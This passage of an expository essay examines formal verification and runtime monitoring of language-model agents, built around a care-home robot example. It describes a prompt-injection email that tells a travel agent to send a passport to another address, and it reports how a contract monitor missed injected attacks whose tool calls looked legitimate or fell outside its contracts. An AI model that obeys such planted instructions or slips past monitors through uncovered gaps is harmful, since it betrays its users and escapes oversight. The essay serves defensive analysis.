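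Tests on labelled requests can provide evidence that a model meets such a contract, but the evidence is only as reliable as the labels. Annotators in the legal study disagreed about nearly one example in five. The home could leave out disputed requests, but then the contract would not cover them.

The model also has to stay the same after the test. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no change in the model's name or version. Within about a month, Claude Opus 4.6 also passed most of the cases it had previously failed 70 times out of 70. Both changes were improvements, but a provider could make a model worse just as quietly, and any such change means the earlier measurements no longer apply. The home can avoid this by running a model whose weights it holds and doesn't change.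 But it can't control its residents in the same way, and a new resident may ask for privacy in a way that nobody in the test did.

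## Can the agent be designed so that less depends on the language model?

The care home cannot prove that its language model will never miss a request for privacy or report a false emergency, but it can redesign the robot to depend less on the model's reports. "Emergency" is the harder predicate to design for, because a false emergency can send the robot into a private room and a missed one can leave someone on the floor.

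### Properties that hold for every output

Engineers can prove some properties without assuming anything about the language model. They have the model checker try every possible report at every step, as it did for the belief-relative property. If a property P holds on every branch, they have proved ⟨true⟩ agent ⟨P⟩.

The belief-relative property says little about what happens to Mrs. Adler, but engineers can prove some more useful properties in the same way. For example, the robot's program could use a counter and a clock to ensure that the robot:

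- enters each room at most six times a day;
- knocks and waits ten seconds before each entry;
- spends at most €50 a day on supplies.

These limits apply to the robot's own actions, which its code controls. The checker only has to track a few extra numbers, such as how often the robot has entered each room.

The method fails for properties that depend on what a person meant. Mrs. Adler may be calling for help or quoting a film, and the model might produce the same report in both cases. If the robot's other inputs are also the same, the robot cannot act correctly in both cases, so no proof can cover every model output.

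One contract can contain both kinds of property. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an AI agent that arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to a designated consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An email from a supposed visa office tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to obey, but the surrounding software refuses because the address is not the consulate's, so it does not have to recognise the email as a trick. The limits on spending and recipients therefore hold whatever the agent's language model does. The hotel rule is different because a language model produces the rating.

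Even the spending limit depends on facts outside the program. If a hotel charges more than the program recorded, the family can exceed its budget without the agent breaking a rule.

Limiting the care robot to six entries a day reduces the harm a false emergency report can do. Someone who keeps saying near a microphone that Mrs. Adler has collapsed can cause at most six interruptions a day. The same limit would also keep the robot out of her room if she really fell after the sixth visit. The home could exempt emergencies, but then a false report would get around the limit.

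The robot can satisfy either of its two rules regardless of the language model's output if it doesn't have to satisfy the other. A robot that never enters a room satisfies the privacy rule. A robot that enters every room every five minutes satisfies the emergency rule with a five-minute deadline, but it interrupts Mrs. Adler and her sister 12 times an hour. To satisfy both rules, the robot needs correct information about whether there is an emergency.

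### Accepting only attested facts

The robot could get this information from a source that is easier to trust. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a theoretical framework for systems that look up facts for a language model, divide statements into three kinds:

- A **base** fact is one that an accepted source states.
- A **derived** fact follows from base facts by declared rules.
- A **hypothesis** is anything else, including whatever a language model believes or a similarity score suggests.

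Only new evidence or a valid derivation can turn a hypothesis into a fact, not a model's score or assertion, however confident. For example, if Mrs. Adler's care record states that she has a heart condition, that is a base fact, but if a model infers it from her conversation, it is a hypothesis.

Wang and Wu prove that if every base fact is true and every rule is valid, then every derived fact is true, because each step applies a valid rule to facts that are already true. The proof needs no assumption about the language model. It depends on the sources and the rules, and Wang and Wu point out that no mathematical proof can establish that a source is correct.

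Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, built a system called EG-VAR that applies a similar idea to questions about tables. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal goal in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.
2. A tool reads the table and records what it found, for example that a certain cell contains "alabama".
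3. A rule that reviewers approved in advance for that table, called a lift, turns the fact about the cell into a fact about the world, such as one about the state of Alabama.
4. The language model proposes an answer and a proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the system labels the answer "verified". If the model finds no acceptable proof, the system declines to answer.

The model cannot create a tool record itself, so every verified answer rests on at least one real reading of the table.

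Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions with formal goals prepared in advance. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly, while Sonnet with the same tools but no proof answered 114 correctly. Ren then changed some tables to contradict what models learn in training and asked two sets of 20 questions about them. EG-VAR's answers always followed the tables. With tools alone, Sonnet's answers followed them 16 times in one set and 18 in the other, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did every time.

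One of the altered tables gave Mont Blanc's height as 4,500 metres, lower than Monte Rosa's 4,634. Mont Blanc is actually higher, so an answer faithful to the table was false. Altering the table was a reasonable way to test whether the system follows its source, but it also shows that a "verified" answer is only as reliable as the table.

The results were worse when the language model also had to write the formal goals. Sonnet answered 84.2% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 87.5%. The goal had the wrong meaning in 3.3% of cases for Sonnet and 1.7% for Opus, and the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong goal. Ren also acknowledges that a wrong lift can certify a wrong claim.

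In the care home, a pull cord could attest emergencies. The tool would record "someone pulled the cord in Room 12 at 14:05", and a lift would turn this into "emergency". The privacy proof needs B emergency ⇒ emergency, so it would now assume that residents pull the cord only in an emergency. This is sometimes false, since a sleeve can catch on a cord, but staff can count the false alarms. The transcript could also serve as a source, but it attests only that somebody said certain words. If a language model decided which words indicate an emergency, the proof would again depend on the model's judgment.

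The cord helps less with the emergency rule. An unconscious resident cannot pull it, so no source attests the emergency and the robot does not believe there is one, whereas a language model might have detected the sound of her fall. Requiring evidence before the robot believes something prevents false beliefs, but it does not prevent missed facts and may cause more of them.

The same problem arises with "private", where the dangerous error is a missed fact. Here the home can reverse the predicate, so that the robot enters for ordinary visits only if it believes "welcome", and it believes this only when the resident has just pressed a button by the door. The dangerous error is then a false belief, which attestation is good at preventing. The drawback is that laundry piles up outside the rooms of residents who forget to press the button.

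The robot can still act on the model's hypotheses when the action breaks neither rule. If the model reports an emergency but nobody has pulled the cord, the robot can ask through the door whether everything is all right, or call a nurse.

### Checking each action while the agent runs

A runtime monitor can check an agent's actions against contracts as the agent runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which does this for agents in which a language model chooses the actions. ContrAgent derives from software made by Sponsio Labs, where two of the researchers work.

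Such an agent affects the world through tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to issue a refund. ContrAgent's contracts use predicates that ordinary code can evaluate from the record of these calls, such as "the agent called the refund tool" or "the amount is at most $42". Temporal logic combines these predicates into rules about a whole run, such as that no refund may come before an approval. Each contract's assumption is about the agent's environment, such as what its tools return, and its guarantee is about what the agent does.

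At each step, every contract has one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it. |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not. |
| ACTIVE | Neither has failed beyond repair. |

Suppose a contract has no assumption and requires a confirmation after every refund. After a refund, the verdict is ACTIVE, because the agent can still send the confirmation. If the run ends without one, the final verdict is FAIL. A contract that limits refunds to $42 can fail earlier. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks the call before any money moves.

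ContrAgent is stricter than the formula A ⇒ G when it supervises a running agent, because it blocks events that would make a contract IDLE as well as those that would make it FAIL. For instance, it can withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result breaks an assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank and a hotel. The written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

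| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The other two safeguards blocked most forbidden tasks but also prevented many permitted ones. With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked fewer forbidden tasks (45%), while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. These agents are now old, and a newer one would probably follow a prompt better, but ContrAgent's decision on a given call does not depend on which model proposed it.

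The verdict does depend on what the contracts cover. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 23 models, ContrAgent detected only about 75% of the unsafe ones. Almost all the misses occurred because no contract covered the violation, not because the software misread a tool call.

A test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and other tool results shows another limit. Across 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that it missed, the agent made no harmful tool call. In the others, the agent called a tool with values that were legitimate in themselves, so the monitor detected no violation.

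A false emergency in the care home would look just as legitimate. Suppose the contract guarantees that the robot never enters a room after a report of "private" unless the latest report says "emergency". A character on Mrs. Adler's television cries that she has fallen, the model reports an emergency, and the robot goes in. The monitor's verdict stays ACTIVE throughout. Model checking has already proved that the robot's rules satisfy this guarantee, so the monitor adds little here. It would be more useful if the language model controlled the robot directly. Even then, the home would have to assume that the contracts cover everything important, that the record of events is accurate and that the reports in it are true.

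### Requiring a proof for each action

A monitor like ContrAgent can enforce only rules that it can evaluate immediately. Ciliberto and colleagues allow more general rules by making the agent prove that each action is permitted. In their design, called PC2, the agent interacts with the outside world only through a program called the Airlock. With every tool call, the agent must submit a proof that the call respects the contract, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while the Airlock only has to check it, which is easy.

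The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. Let C be the contract's clauses, s the recorded state before the call and s′ any state that can occur during or after it. Each tool comes with a model, D, of the states it may produce. For every s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C, the agent must prove:

D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′), for every s′

In words, whatever the tool might do, the clauses will still hold. The agent must also prove that D allows at least one s′. Without this condition, a call that the model did not cover would pass vacuously. (The full version also allows for changes while the Airlock checks the proof.)

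For example, if the travel agent has already committed 900 of its 2,000 euros, it can prove that a booking capped at 1,100 euros is safe, but not one capped at 1,101. The contract doesn't limit individual payments, so the agent can divide the money in any way.

These proofs concern records, and getting from the records to the world requires three assumptions:

- **Coverage:** each tool's model includes every recorded state that can occur while the tool runs. If a booking can add a fee to the recorded total, the model must include the fee.
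- **Fidelity:** the records remain a valid description of the world. If the record says that the family has committed at most 900 euros, the hotel must not be able to charge 1,000.
- **Adequacy:** whenever the records are valid and satisfy the clauses, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.

Given these and some assumptions about the Airlock itself, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the world stays safe throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. They also assume that the agent can act only through the Airlock. They have checked proofs in Lean but leave it to later work to test whether agents can find proofs quickly enough and whether people can write contracts that match their intentions.

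Some clauses need a judgement that no formula can express. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its recorded verdict as the truth. The hotel ratings come from such an expert. If the agent asks again about the same hotel with the same evidence, it gets the recorded rating, so it cannot keep asking until it gets a better one.

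The care home could appoint its language model as the expert on emergencies. What it would then have to assume depends on what the record "emergency" means:

| Meaning of the record | Fidelity | Adequacy for the privacy rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model judged that there was an emergency | holds if the software stores the verdict correctly | holds only if the model's verdict is right |
| Someone needs urgent help | holds only if the model's verdict is right | follows from the robot's rule |

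The home can choose where to put the assumption, but the proof depends on it either way. The family can agree to accept the model's rating of a hotel because they decide what is good enough for their trip, but whether Mrs. Adler has fallen doesn't depend on what anyone agrees to.

PC2 also mainly prevents forbidden actions, while the emergency rule requires an action. If the agent cannot find a proof in time, it does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues handle deadlines with a control routine that the Airlock runs by itself. In their travel example, the routine ends the contract and refunds the fee if the agent has not finished within 30 days. The care home could use a similar routine to call a nurse whenever nobody has checked on a resident for a set time. This would work even if the language model reported nothing, as long as the clock works and a nurse responds.

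### Attaching a probability

If the home has to rely on the model for some facts, it can try to estimate how often the model is right and calculate what follows for the whole system. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to do this and use a care-home robot as their example. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model writes a plan, which passes through three layers of checks:

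| Layer | What it checks | Example | Illustrative probability that its guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | whether the plan follows the request, the policies and ethical rules | rejects a visit during rest hours | 0.95 |
| Operational | whether the robot may act in the current conditions | blocks Room 15 during a clinical procedure | 0.90 |
| Functional | whether each movement is safe | stops when a resident steps into the corridor | 0.92 |

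Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check cannot replace the three checks, because they need information that becomes available at different times. For instance, a plan can be checked against policy before the robot moves, but nobody can know then who will step into the corridor.

The simplest way to combine the figures is to add up the chances of failure. These are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, so the chance that at least one layer fails is at most 0.23, and the chance that all three guarantees hold is at least 0.77. In general:

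P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

Here p_U, p_O and p_F are the probabilities for the user, operational and functional layers. The bound holds regardless of how the layers' failures are related, which is useful because several layers may use the same language model.

The chain rule gives the exact probability:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

The term p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. Bensalem and colleagues suppose these are 0.94 and 0.96, because the earlier layers remove some plans that would have caused trouble later. The result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.86. The improvement over 0.77 comes from these conditional probabilities, which are illustrative and would have to be measured in a real home.

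Multiplying the separate probabilities instead gives 0.79, which is correct only in special cases, such as when the layers fail independently. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a system that checks a language model's outputs against contracts. The system also multiplies the success rates of different groups of checks, although Leoveanu-Condrei acknowledges that they may depend on each other. It is safer to count the runs in which every check passes.

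A probability also needs a time period. Bensalem and colleagues describe a measure from another framework, *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026). Under this measure, an agent meets a contract if, with confidence 1 − δ, the contract holds with probability at least p over a window of k steps. Suppose the care robot takes one step a minute, k is 60 and p is 0.99. The robot may then break the contract in one hour out of every hundred, or about once every four days. The chance of a whole day without a violation could be as low as 79% if the hours are independent, or 76% if they are not.

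Independence between runs matters even more when engineers estimate the probabilities. The bound of 0.77 allows for layers that fail together, but it assumes that 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 are correct. The usual ways of estimating such figures require independent trials, and a language-model agent's steps are not independent, because each one depends on what is already in the conversation. One early misunderstanding can cause many later errors.

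Suppose the home tests the model on 1,000 calls for help and it recognises all of them. If the calls are independent, the home can be 95% confident that the model misses no more than 0.3%. But suppose the calls come from 20 residents, 50 from each, and the model either always or never recognises a particular resident's way of asking. The test then amounts to only 20 trials, and the miss rate among new residents could be as high as 14%. This is plausible because language models can repeat the same mistake whenever the same case comes up.

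Bensalem and colleagues list several statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but say that none yet handles the combination of dependent steps, different kinds of layer and a shared language model. They therefore describe their formulas as a target for certification and do not claim that anyone can use them to certify a robot today. Combining estimates also reduces confidence. If the home is 95% confident in each of three estimates, it can only be sure of having at least 85% confidence that all three are right.

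The home also has to choose the right probability to estimate for "emergency". Suppose the model reports on 40 rooms once a minute and wrongly reports an emergency in one of every 10,000 reports. The assumption B emergency ⇒ emergency then holds in 99.99% of reports. But the model makes 57,600 reports a day, so it produces about 40 false emergencies a week. If there is one real emergency a week and the model detects it, only about one in 41 of the robot's beliefs in an emergency is true.

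## What does the proof tell anyone if the contract cannot be verified?

Suppose the care home has improved the robot's design as far as it can and still cannot show that the language model meets its contract. It has a proof that A ⇒ P, where A is the assumption about the model's reports and P is the world property, but no proof of A.

### A bound on the chance of failure

P holds in every run in which A holds, so any run in which P fails is also a run in which A fails. Writing Pr for probability, this means:

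Pr(P fails) ≤ Pr(A fails)

The inequality holds regardless of how the language model works or how its errors are related. To use it, the home needs only the probability that the model breaks its contract at some point in the run.

That chance grows quickly. Suppose the model breaks the contract in one of every 1,000 decisions about entering a room. The chance of at least one breach is at most the sum of the chances for the separate decisions. If the breaches are independent, we can also calculate it exactly:

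| Decisions | Summed bound | Chance of at least one breach, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

After 1,000 decisions, the upper bound on the chance of failure reaches 100% and is no longer informative. A robot that makes six decisions a day about each of 40 rooms reaches 1,000 decisions in just over four days.

A bound on the rate of improper entries remains informative for longer. The care robot relies only on the latest report when it enters a room, so each improper entry requires its own breach. Improper entries therefore can't outnumber breaches, and in this example they occur on average at most once about every four days, however long the robot runs. This argument would fail for the rescue robot because it can act on one mistake for the rest of its search.

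These figures are upper limits, because a breach does not always cause harm. The care robot's assumption rules out seven of the 16 combinations of facts and beliefs, but only three of those seven let the robot intrude on someone who has asked for privacy and has no emergency. Likewise, most of the motorway runs in which InterFuser broke its perception contract ended without a crash.

If nobody has measured how often the model breaks its contract, the inequality gives no upper limit. But the home can also use it to get a minimum number of breaches from confirmed complaints, without anyone labeling transcripts. Whenever staff confirm that the robot walked in on a resident who wanted privacy and had no emergency, they know that A was false. The true number of breaches may be much higher, since some do no harm and some residents don't complain.

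### Which side is at fault

The proof rules out a fault in the agent's decision rules as the cause of an improper entry. If the robot's log shows that it believed "emergency" when it entered, that belief was false. If the log shows no such belief, the robot cannot have believed "private" either, so it missed a request.

Programming-language researchers have a similar theorem. In some programs, a tool has checked the type of every value, such as number or text, in one part of the code, and nobody has checked the rest. A test called a cast examines values as they pass between the two parts. Wadler and Findler (2009) showed in *Well-typed programs can't be blamed* that if a cast fails, the fault lies with the less precisely typed side. For example, if unchecked code passes the word "seven" to a checked function that adds numbers, the unchecked code is to blame.

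The care robot's program is like the checked code, and the language model is like the unchecked code. A computer can tell whether a value is a number as it crosses the boundary, but nothing tests whether "private" is true when the report reaches the robot. The error therefore comes to light only if someone finds out what Mrs. Adler said. The supplier's side also has many parts, so the fault could lie in the microphone, the speech recogniser, the model, or the definition of what counts as a request for privacy.

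Fault in this sense also differs from responsibility. If the home installed the model knowing that it missed one request in 50, the program's correctness is a poor excuse to give Mrs. Adler.

### Judging an agent as we judge a pilot

Fisher and Dennis think it is worth certifying that an agent never knowingly makes a bad choice, even if its beliefs may be wrong. Their best argument is that we also judge pilots on the information they had. An agent has an advantage over a pilot because engineers can check its decisions in advance for every combination of beliefs.

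But we also judge people on how they form their beliefs. Pilots have to pass eye tests and learn to read their instruments, and a court may ask whether someone should have known about a danger. A carer who never listened to residents would never knowingly ignore a request for privacy, but we wouldn't call that good care.

Fisher and colleagues can reply that they claim to answer only the question about the agent's choices, which is a fair description of their research. But a certificate based on their proof alone would cover less than a pilot's licence does.

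### Proofs about models of the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat decided an attack was unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) thought that a proof that the warning system's program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write a program in terms of a model of the world, and every model leaves something out. For example, some traffic lights detect cars by their metal, so they may not respond to a bicycle. A correctness proof relates the program to the model, but the program acts in the world, which includes the things the model leaves out. Smith argued that there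 was no theory of how models relate to the world.

Smith also warned that designers who cannot specify how people will behave may specify the system's internal actions instead. They might then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, but what matters is that it launches a missile only if an attack is real. He saw no value in showing that "one cog in a misshapen wheel is a very nice cog indeed". Belief-relative properties are open to the same objection, because they replace what is true with what the agent believes.

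Peter Ladkin reads Smith as holding that a design based on a model cannot be rigorously verified by mathematics. That conclusion would be too strong, since a proof can be rigorous and still depend on a stated condition. Smith called program verification an important new technology and objected mainly to its name, which suggests that a "verified" program will do what people intend.

Assume-guarantee reasoning answers part of Smith's objection by stating the link between model and world as a premise. For the warning system, one premise would have been B attack ⇒ attack. An engineer who had to defend that premise might have asked what else reflects radar signals, but might still not have thought of the moon. Stating an assumption only gives people a chance to find the exceptions.

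The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in *Program Verification* (1988). We can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and we can learn what it does only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

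The article drew furious letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field and argued that its purpose was not to give an absolute guarantee. But some of the field's founders had come close to promising one. Jon Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare's claim that, in principle, people can deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

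Barwise, a logician, thought program verification was no more mysterious than other applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and we make mistakes when we confuse the model with the world. Other critics of Fetzer had pointed out that a physical logic gate behaves almost exactly like the mathematical function it represents, and Barwise agreed that models of computers are unusually good.

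This is a strong defence of the proof about the care robot's program, which runs on ordinary hardware. It gives little support to the assumption about the robot's inputs. Engineers have excellent models of logic gates, but nobody has a comparable model of how the report "private: no" relates to what Mrs. Adler wants.

Barwise also describes an earlier attack, by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis in 1979. They argued that mathematicians check one another's proofs, but hardly anyone will read a long, dull proof about a program. This objection applies less to the care robot than to most software, because a machine checks the proof and the assumption is two lines long, so the home's manager can read it and disagree with it.

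### Unearned confidence

A more practical worry is that people will mistake a conditional proof for an unconditional one, especially if nobody has written the condition down. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) constructs an example to show how easily this can happen.

His robot clears rubbish from a grid. It keeps a record of how much rubbish is in each square, picks rubbish up and takes it to a bin. To prove that the robot will finish, Winikoff defines a score with three parts:

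- the rubbish on record in the squares that the robot has examined;
- half the amount that the robot is carrying;
- for each unexamined square, one more than the most rubbish that any square can hold.

Examining a square, picking up rubbish and dropping it each lower the score. Moving leaves the score unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. The score must therefore reach zero, at which point the grid is clean.

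The proof looks convincing, but it assumes without saying so that there is at least one bin and that the robot's record is correct. Winikoff ran the program with incorrect records and saw several kinds of behaviour. Here is how they would arise in a square, if the robot can carry at least five units:

| Rubbish in the square | Robot's record | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The robot never cleans the square, and stops in the belief that the whole grid is clean. |
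| 5 | 3 | It removes all five units, which leaves −2 on record, and later halts with an error. |
| 5 | 4 | It removes all five units, which leaves −1 on record. The program uses −1 to mean "unknown", so the robot looks again and corrects the record. |
| 0 | 3 | It tries to pick up the missing rubbish forever. |

The false record is harmless in the third case only because of how the programmer happened to store "unknown". An engineer could not have learned from the proof which of these outcomes to expect.

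Language models add another way to lose track of a condition. Dantas and colleagues describe a "false-assurance problem" caused by formal translations that are correct in form but not in meaning. A proof based on such a translation may be valid but apply to a different requirement from the one intended.

Dickson applies the wider criticism to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its code would not make the software fail, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. He expects no strong guarantees in the near future about how AI systems behave in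 the physical world.

Winikoff cites older figures that support the same conclusion. Of about 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992, more than 90% resulted from faulty interaction between people and computers, about 4% from physical faults and no more than 3% from software bugs. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a column that the blogger egdaylight connects with Smith's paper. The figures suggest that a proof about code leaves most of the danger in place. They don't show that work on code is wasted, since bugs may cause few deaths partly because engineers look so hard for them.

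Dickson's critics say that his standard is too demanding. One reader objected that the proposals are often narrower than he suggests. For example, a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating the human body. In the comments on Dickson's article, a commenter who co-wrote one of the proposals added that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter, who also favours designing software for proof, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

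The care home's pull cord is a modest example of designing for verification, since staff can check the assumption behind it.

Dickson's main targets include Dalrymple and colleagues, the team behind *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want engineers to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. If engineers cannot produce a full proof, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a weaker result, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure. Their approach does not require the AI system itself to be interpretable.

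This partly meets Smith's objection. The world model becomes a separate document that people can examine, criticise and improve, so someone could check whether it includes the moon. But a world model for the care robot would have to describe how residents ask for privacy, which the home could not write down for the language model's contract. The approach lets people see that this description is missing, but it doesn't supply one.

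Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a position between the two camps in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several methods, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

### Bugs in verified software

Verified software that people have examined for bugs provides a more direct test. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each system came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested it under difficult conditions and found 16 bugs:

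| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other software | 11 | A server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one did not. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program. |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail. |
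| The protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

The last row is good evidence for verification, because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for these bugs over more than eight months.

The other rows support the critics, since nearly all the problems were at the boundary between the verified part and everything else. The boundary code was usually only a few hundred lines long, but nine of the 11 bugs there could make a server crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from verified code. The server ran out of memory, which the proof did not account for, when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

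Another bug resembles the care robot's problem with voices on the television. One system used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but did not mark the spaces and line breaks that were part of a user's own text. A user could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and the servers would carry out both.

The specification bugs show how experts can misread what a proof covers. One system contained code to stop a server from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not cover repeated requests. The developers replied that they knew this and had never thought the property they proved included that protection. Many of the system's users would probably have assumed that it did.

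The researchers suggest testing specifications by deliberately adding bugs to a program and checking that verification fails. The care home could delete the robot's check for "private" and run the model checker again. If the proof still succeeded, the care home would have been verifying the wrong property.

They also built a set of tests that leaves out the verified code and concentrates on the boundary, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. This is some of the best evidence that a conditional proof is useful even before anyone discharges its assumptions, because engineers can use it to decide where to focus their testing. For the care robot, that means testing the language model and the code that reads its reports.

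Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. Derek Jones objected on the System Safety mailing list (2017) that the study doesn't compare the verified systems with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost, which he argued is the comparison that matters. The proofs may have removed the protocol bugs, but the same effort spent on testing might have removed them too.

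The unverified part of the care robot is also harder to fix or verify than the unverified parts of these systems. Engineers could repair most of the 11 bugs by rewriting ordinary code, and could eventually extend the proofs to cover that code, but they cannot do either for a language model's understanding of what residents mean.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a smaller study of checks on language models, found a similar pattern. It describes a checker that passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model it was supposed to check then gave it the wrong problems. Across four case studies, in areas such as mathematics and medical diagnosis, Yin traced every failure to what the checker had to treat as true rather than to the checker's own judgement. Yin designed the case studies to illustrate this idea, so they are weaker evidence than the bugs in the three verified systems.

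### How researchers state their assumptions

The usual defence of a conditional proof is that its condition is there for anyone to read. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) checked how often this is true in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, their survey of 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. They describe the role of an assumption like this:

guarantee about the model ∧ assumption ⇒ guarantee about the real system

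The assumption has to connect the model with the real system, so without it the proof applies only to the model. The researchers extracted every assumption they could find, whether the paper stated it openly or only implied it, and labelled each by subject. An assumption could have several labels:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model | 53.8% |
| The environment, people, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
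| Physical behaviour, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of guarantee labels. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees about performance or about whether a solution exists.

Assumptions about neural networks were rare too, even though many of the systems used such networks. Most papers treated a network like any other mathematical function. Li and colleagues call the result an "attribution gap", because if the guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. These papers therefore lose one of the main benefits of a conditional proof, which is that a failure can be assigned to one side.

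One paper in the survey proves that a controller is safe as long as at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. An engineer can test and monitor that condition, and judge whether a particular sensor is likely to meet it.

The survey's researchers labelled the assumptions by hand, and their broad category for mathematical models may have absorbed some assumptions about sensing. They excluded research on how people interact with such systems. Authors may also have left out assumptions to save space, so the figures describe published papers and not necessarily the engineering behind them. Despite these limits, the figures support the critics' worry about unearned confidence, because readers can't dispute an assumption that a paper doesn't state.

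### An honest claim for the care robot

The care home would mislead people if it advertised a robot "formally verified to respect residents' privacy", because that description leaves out the condition the proof depends on.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state what a guarantee requires of the sensors and show how the result changes if the sensors are better or worse. When chance is involved, they recommend giving two figures, one for the risk during operation and one for the risk that the test data were unrepresentative. In the care home, "fewer than one request in 100" would be the first figure and "with 95% confidence" the second.

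The claim should also cover how much work the robot gets done, since a robot could avoid intruding by never entering a room. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, safeguards blocked 94% of an AI agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly.

With invented test results, an honest claim might read:

> The program never sends the robot into a room when it believes the resident has asked for privacy, unless it also believes there is an emergency. A model checker confirmed this for every combination of these beliefs. The beliefs come from a language model, which can be wrong. If it misses a request for privacy or reports an emergency that isn't real, the robot may walk in on someone who wants to be left alone. Nobody has proved that the language model avoids these mistakes. The home tested it on one request from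 each of 300 residents of similar homes, and it missed none. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than one such request in 100. In a four-week trial, it reported about 40 false emergencies a week, and about four of those sent the robot into a room whose resident had asked for privacy. The robot completed nine out of ten deliveries. These results apply to this version of the language model and to residents who speak English within range of a microphone. They do not show that the robot will come if someone needs help.

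This description is much less attractive than "formally verified", but more useful to a manager deciding whether to buy the robot. The proof takes up only the first paragraph. The manager would probably ask first about the four intrusions a week, which come from false emergencies. A pull cord in each room might prevent most of them.
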